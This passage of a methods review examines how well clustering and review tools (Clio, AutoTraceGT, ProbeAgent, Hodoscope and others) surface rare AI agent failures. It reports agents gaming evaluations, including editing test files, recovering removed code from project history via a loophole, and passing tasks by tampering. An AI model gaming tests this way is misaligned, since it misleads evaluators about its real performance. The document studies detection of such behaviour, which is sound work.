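Like purity, the score can therefore stay high even when a whole category is lost. The 5% success rate for guessing suggests about 20 categories but not whether they were equal in size, since picking one of 20 at random is right 5% of the time whatever their sizes. If they were equal, each had about 974 conversations, and Clio misplaced about 1,170 in total. It could have lost one entire category and still scored 95%. Tamkin and colleagues also plot each category's original and reconstructed share. This is more informative because a lost category would appear as a gap, though the plot would not show two categories exchanging equal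 numbers of conversations.

The test also doesn't measure mistakes within a broad category. If "software development" were one of the categories, ordinary completions and test tampering would both belong to it, and Grouping 1 would have no errors. Like planted cases, synthetic conversations may be easier to cluster than real ones. The 94% is good evidence that Clio can map what people use a model for, but it provides little evidence about how well Clio finds rare failures.

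### Coherence and stability

Saban had no reference labels for his 1,253 difficult tasks, so he relied on the silhouette. His 25 clusters scored 0.119, which he calls modest. He writes that he used the silhouette to choose how much weight to give the text, but three of the five other weights he tried scored higher.

To show that the clusters reflect real patterns of shared failure, he ran a permutation test. He kept the cluster labels fixed, shuffled each model's results among the tasks, and recomputed the silhouette. Shuffling preserves each model's pass rate but breaks any link between one model's failures and another's. In 1,000 shuffles, the silhouette averaged −0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.011, and never reached the 0.140 from a fresh run on the real data.

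This test is weaker than it looks, because the algorithm had fitted the labels to the real data and not to the shuffled data. Suppose two models each fail half of all tasks, independently of each other. Sorting the tasks by result gives four clusters with identical profiles inside each, so the silhouette is 1. Shuffling the results but keeping the old labels lowers the silhouette to about 0. The test would find a highly significant pattern even though the two models' failures are independent. A fairer test would recluster each shuffled data set. Saban decided that 1,000 new clusterings would take too much computation, but 50 would have been enough to reach the 2% significance level.

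The fresh run also produced 23 clusters instead of 25, which Saban attributes to the algorithm's sensitivity to its random starting point. The ARI between the two runs would give an idea of how many tasks moved, which the number of clusters doesn't show.

A silhouette can be very high for clusters that mix different failures. Saban also applied his method to 363 multi-turn conversation tasks and five models, and obtained six clusters with a silhouette of 0.92. The largest has 162 tasks, and all five models failed almost all of them. These tasks form a very tight cluster because their profiles are nearly identical. But their most common categories include ambiguous requests, formatting and constraints that accumulate over several turns, so the models may have failed for different reasons.

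The single-turn data have the same problem. The largest cluster had 278 tasks, 22% of the total, before Saban split it in two. He classes 836 of the 1,253 tasks as universal failures. Twelve of his 18 models have no results for the programming and instruction-following benchmarks, and he selected tasks using four of the other six. If all four fail a programming task, only two measured results can vary, so such tasks have at most four profiles. Only the text, which has a weight of 0.1, could distinguish a rare failure mode among them.

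Profiles work better when the models differ. One of the six multi-turn clusters has only ten tasks. DeepSeek passed all ten, while the GPT and Claude models mostly failed them. Saban treats this cluster as a hypothesis to test on more data, but it shows that his method can isolate a group with a prevalence of 3%.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, measured the stability of whole lists of categories. Their system, AutoTraceGT, automates grounded theory, a method social scientists use to develop categories from interviews and other texts. A language model labels what happens in each transcript, groups the labels into categories, and merges these into a running list called a codebook. The researchers compared codebooks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The median similarity was 0.929 between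 codebooks from repeated runs on different transcripts with the same model and benchmark, and 0.791 between codebooks from different settings.

These figures show whether the codebooks have similar content overall, but not whether one rare failure mode is missing, because a single category has little effect on the similarity score. When Lu and colleagues changed the instructions so that the model no longer preferred merging categories to adding new ones, the codebook grew from 20 categories to 26. Its similarity to the original was still 0.957, higher than the average of 0.923 between ordinary repeats.

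### Predicting failures

Clusters may be useful even if nobody can say whether they are correct. Saban tested this by leaving out one model at a time. He built the clusters from the other 17 models, sampled some tasks, and used the left-out model's results on them to estimate which clusters it found hardest. He then compared the estimated order with the order based on all tasks, using Kendall's τ:

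τ = (pairs of clusters in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A τ of 0.81 means that about 90% of the pairs are in the right order, if there are no ties. The table gives the average τ for four ways of choosing the tasks. Uncertainty sampling picks the tasks that should be most informative individually.

| Tasks sampled | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
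| Spread over benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Spread over clusters | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Spreading the sample over the clusters helps when the evaluator can run only a few dozen tasks. This is partly because the goal is to rank the clusters, which favours a method that samples from every one. Kendall's τ gives a cluster of ten tasks the same weight as one of 200. That is useful when searching for rare failures, but a failure mode that was merged into a larger cluster does not appear in the ranking.

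Saban also predicted which clusters a left-out model would fail by looking at the model with the most similar results. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.88, compared with 0.74 for following the majority of models. AUC is the probability that the prediction ranks a cluster the model fails above one it doesn't. A model counts as failing a cluster if it fails at least half of the tasks in it. If ten tasks in a cluster of 100 share a rare failure mode, a model that fails only those ten has a failure rate of 10%, so it doesn't count as failing the cluster.

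Lu and colleagues used a classifier to predict whether a run would fail from the categories that a model had detected in the first half of the run. For comparison, they embedded the same half-runs, grouped them into ten clusters with k-means, and gave the classifier the cluster numbers instead. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. When GPT-5-mini detected the categories, the k-means clusters scored higher than the categories on customer-service tasks (0.268 against 0.151), but lower on software engineering (0.305 against 0.350) and web browsing (0.180 against 0.374).

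These evaluations rely on the recorded outcome being correct. An agent that passes its task's tests by tampering with them is recorded as a success, so an accurate category for tampering might not improve a codebook's score. A rare failure mode also has little effect on a correlation computed over all runs.

*ProbeAgent* describes a more direct test, which works even for a failure that has occurred only once. A language model proposes a cause for the failure and builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change other details, such as the subject or the file format. The same agent then attempts them. The error counts as a habit of the agent if there are at least three usable new tasks and it recurs in at least two-thirds of them. Of 119 explanations tested, 20 met this standard. The error recurred less often for 26 and not at all for 48, and the other 25 had fewer than three usable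 tasks.

This approach doesn't depend on prevalence, because the evaluator creates new cases instead of waiting for them. But with only three tasks, an error that would recur in a quarter of suitable tasks has a 42% chance of not appearing at all.

### Agreement between descriptions and new cases

*ProbeAgent* also gives the clearest example of a score that stays fairly high after a grouping collapses. Its method groups written explanations of agent failures. It links two failures if the embeddings of their explanations are very similar, or if they are moderately similar and a language model judges that the failures have the same cause. Links can form chains, so if failure A is linked to B and B to C, all three end up in the same group even when A and C have little in common.

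To break such chains, every group K with more than one member must satisfy

d_in(K) − d_out(K) ≥ μ,

where d_in is the average similarity between its members, d_out is the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside the group, and μ is a margin that the researchers choose. If a group doesn't satisfy this, the method removes its weakest links until it falls apart, then checks the pieces.

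With a margin of 0.05, the method divided 961 failures into 505 groups. Without the constraint, it produced 23 groups, one of which contained 650 failures, but the main score, held-out agreement, fell only from 91.8% to 78.0%. A second evaluation gave 91.4% with the constraint and 70.7% without it.

The researchers compute this agreement in four steps:

1. They set aside every fourth failure before the grouping starts.
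2. The method groups the remaining failures, and a language model writes a description of each group.
3. The model reads the descriptions and assigns each of the failures set aside to a group, or to none.
4. For each assigned failure, the same model compares it with the first member of the chosen group, without seeing the description, and decides whether the two have the same cause.

Agreement is the share of assigned failures that pass the last step. Unassigned failures don't count because they have no chosen group whose first member the model could compare them with. This makes agreement a form of precision, and it creates the same problem as dropping the items that HDBSCAN leaves unclustered. If no group's description fits test tampering, the tampering runs that were set aside will probably remain unassigned and so be left out of the calculation. *ProbeAgent* does not report the share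 of failures that were assigned.

Suppose each new case joins the cluster that already holds similar cases, and treat that cluster's first member as a random one. The chance that the new case belongs to the same class as the first member is then the new case's BCubed precision, which is the share of the cluster that belongs to its class. For Grouping 1, the expected agreement would be 0.961.

The 78.0% agreement for the 23 groups is surprisingly high if the 505 groups, which are only another output of the method, are used as the reference. None of the 505 has more than 11 members, so a failure in the group of 650 would match a random member of that group less than 2% of the time. Even if every failure outside that group matched, overall agreement would be about a third. Perhaps few of the failures set aside went to the large group, because it is hard to write a description that fits 650 different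 failures. Or the judging model may assign the same cause to many pairs that the constraint separates.

Pair-counting measures would have shown the collapse much more clearly. The group of 650 contains 210,925 pairs, while the 505 groups contain at most about 2,100, so pair precision would be at most 1% and the ARI at most about 0.01.

Agreement is also insensitive to the opposite error, splitting one behaviour across several groups. If 20 tampering runs were divided among ten groups, a new tampering run could go to any of them and the model would confirm the match. Such splitting is plausible here because 381 of the 505 groups contain a single failure. On a larger set of 1,244 failures, lowering the margin from 0.05 to 0.02 reduced the number of groups from 659 to 565 but changed agreement by less than one percentage point. The researchers chose the lower margin because it produced more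 groups containing failures from several agents.

Two people also checked the descriptions of 30 assigned failures. Each person saw a failure with its own group's description and, separately, with the description of a similar group. One accepted 28 of the correct descriptions and the other 26, and each rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives. This check is independent of the judging model, which matters because that model both assigns the failures and confirms the assignments. With 30 cases, however, the 83% rejection rate has a 95% interval of 66% to 93%, and the sample included no unassigned failures.

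### Coverage of known failure modes

When people have listed the failure modes, researchers can check which ones a method finds. Lu and colleagues ran AutoTraceGT on 200 failed agent runs from three benchmarks, for which experts had already compiled lists of failure types and explained each failure in writing. GPT-5 then judged which of AutoTraceGT's categories matched which of the experts', and whether any category covered the written explanation of each run. Lu and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which a model reads as many runs as fit in its context window and writes the codebook in one pass.

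| | ALFWorld (household tasks) | GAIA (research questions) | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failure modes on the human list | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| AutoTraceGT categories | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Human modes covered | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Human modes covered in one pass | 60.0% | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| AutoTraceGT categories matched to a human mode | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Runs whose explanation is covered | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |

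The share of human modes covered gives each failure mode the same weight, however rare it is. Missing one of 15 modes costs almost seven percentage points, far more than the same loss would normally cost on the ARI. Of the measures in these studies, this one is among the most likely to expose a lost failure mode, provided that the mode is on the list. (The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of modes on lists of these lengths, so readers can't work out how many were missed.)

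Coverage compares definitions, though, not the placement of runs. A codebook can define test tampering well while most of the tampering runs are in another category. One broad category can also cover several human modes. On GAIA, AutoTraceGT covered 73.7% of the modes on the list, but its categories covered the explanations of only 58.0% of the runs.

The judging model seems reliable enough for this comparison. Two graduate students checked 100 pairs of human and automatic categories. Their kappas with the model were 0.66 and 0.76, similar to the 0.74 between the two students. They found more matches than the model did, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher. They also reviewed the 17 AutoTraceGT categories that had no human counterpart, and considered all of them real behaviours and agreed that 14 were related to failure. This suggests that an unmatched category is often a gap in the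 human list. In one of the unmatched categories, the agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before.

A more serious limit for rare failures is that AutoTraceGT doesn't read every transcript. It takes them in batches of 30 and stops once new categories make up less than a fifth of the changes in two consecutive batches. On one benchmark with 1,980 customer-service runs, it stopped after three batches, or about 90 runs. A random sample of 90 runs has a 16% chance of containing no case of a failure mode that occurs in 2% of runs, and a 64% chance if the failure mode occurs in 0.5%. The codebook can look complete only because the common behaviours have stopped producing new categories.

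*OmicsBench* also compares automatically discovered failure modes with a fixed list, using failed attempts at 150 bioinformatics subtasks. The researchers took ten failure modes from an earlier benchmark and added three of their own. A language model assigned each failed attempt as many of the 13 modes as the evidence supported. The model separately described each failure in general terms, and HDBSCAN clustered the descriptions. After setting aside three clusters, the researchers had 12 named failure modes covering 42% of the failed attempts.

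That 42% is the share of attempts in a named cluster, which is different from the coverage in the previous table. The paper attributes most of the remaining 58% to one-off mechanisms that are too rare to cluster. This is hard to confirm from the clustering alone, because HDBSCAN can also leave a recurring failure unassigned if the descriptions of that failure aren't close together.

Grok 4.3 was the most unusual agent under both methods. On the fixed list, invented or placeholder output made up 20% of the failure modes assigned to it, compared with at most 7% for any other combination. In the clusters, writing an answer from memory accounted for half of Grok 4.3's clustered attempts and at most 7% of any other agent's. This agreement is reassuring, but whether a failure mode is discovered can depend on which agents are in the sample. Without Grok 4.3, there might have been too few attempts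 with answers written from memory to form a cluster.

The same language model assigned the labels in both methods, so it could have made the same mistakes in each. Repeated passes over the fixed list had a kappa of 0.76, so the model was fairly consistent. The paper acknowledges that nobody checked the model's labels against human ones. Since both methods label the same attempts, their results could be compared in a contingency table, and extended BCubed could handle attempts with several labels. The resulting score would measure how far the two methods agree, but it wouldn't show which is right.

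### Review effort

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer has to read before finding the first confirmed misbehaviour. Their tool, Hodoscope, suggests a reading order that favours actions from regions of its map where one model or type of task has many more actions than the others. It also spreads the choices over the map so that the reviewer doesn't keep reading similar actions.

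They tested the order on three sets of agent actions. In Commit0, agents rewrite code removed from a software library. In ImpossibleBench, the tasks are unsolvable by design, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The third set comes from SWE-bench. Fixed rules identified clear misbehaviour, such as editing a test file or reading the project's history to find the answer. The last three rows of the table give the average position of the first such action over ten trials, each using a random half of the data.

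| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actions to search | 940 | 26,375 | 4,006 |
| Clear misbehaviour | 163 (17.3%) | 297 (1.1%) | 132 (3.3%) |
| First found with Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| First found with HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| First found in random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The results for random order are close to the expected values. If *k* of *n* actions are misbehaviour, the expected position of the first is (n + 1)/(k + 1), which gives 6, 89 and 30.

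Zhong and colleagues fitted HDBSCAN to the actions of the other models, then ranked the target model's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. On SWE-bench, finding cheating this way took three times as long as reading actions at random, even though they had chosen the minimum cluster size that gave the best result on the known answers, which a real reviewer couldn't do. They explain that this ranking can't distinguish an isolated oddity from a behaviour that the target model repeats often. A reviewer therefore reads many odd but harmless actions before reaching the repeated cheating.

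When Zhong and colleagues embedded the raw text of the actions instead of summaries, the first misbehaviour on SWE-bench moved from position 3 to position 31. Replacing the language and embedding models with older, weaker ones made little difference.

Hodoscope also led to the discovery of a previously unreported loophole in Commit0, which let agents recover the removed code from the project's history. This discovery is stronger evidence than a test on known cases. After the maintainers closed the loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

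Review effort is close to what an evaluator cares about, and a failure mode buried among ordinary runs would increase it. But the position of the first case doesn't show how easily a reviewer could find the rest. Hodoscope's first 20 suggestions for ImpossibleBench contained only 1.2 clear cases on average, partly because the tool is designed to move on to other behaviours. Zhong and colleagues also warn that misbehaviour in very few runs may not form a visible cluster, and the rarest behaviour they tested had 297 cases. They add that the tool loses much of its advantage when all the models misbehave equally often.

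The worked example shows how merging and scattering affect these measures. Suppose each cluster's name describes its most common class, and an analyst reads one random transcript from each cluster in turn until they find a case of tampering.

| | Grouping 1 (merged) | Grouping 2 (isolated) | Grouping 3 (scattered) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected description agreement | 0.961 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Classes covered by a cluster name | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
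| Average position of the first tampering run | 68 | 2.5 | 47 |
| Transcripts in clusters that contain tampering | 720 | 20 | 1,000 |

In random order, the first tampering run would come at position 48 on average. Grouping 1 is worse because the analyst spends half of the reading on the cluster of reported failures, which contains no tampering. Grouping 3 is about as good as random order and better than Grouping 1, so this measure, like the ARI, gives scattering a better score than merging.

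The last row gives the order an analyst looking for tampering would choose. It is the amount the analyst would have to read to find every case, even knowing which clusters contain some. Splitting the ordinary completions further would not change it. However, giving each transcript its own cluster would also score 20.
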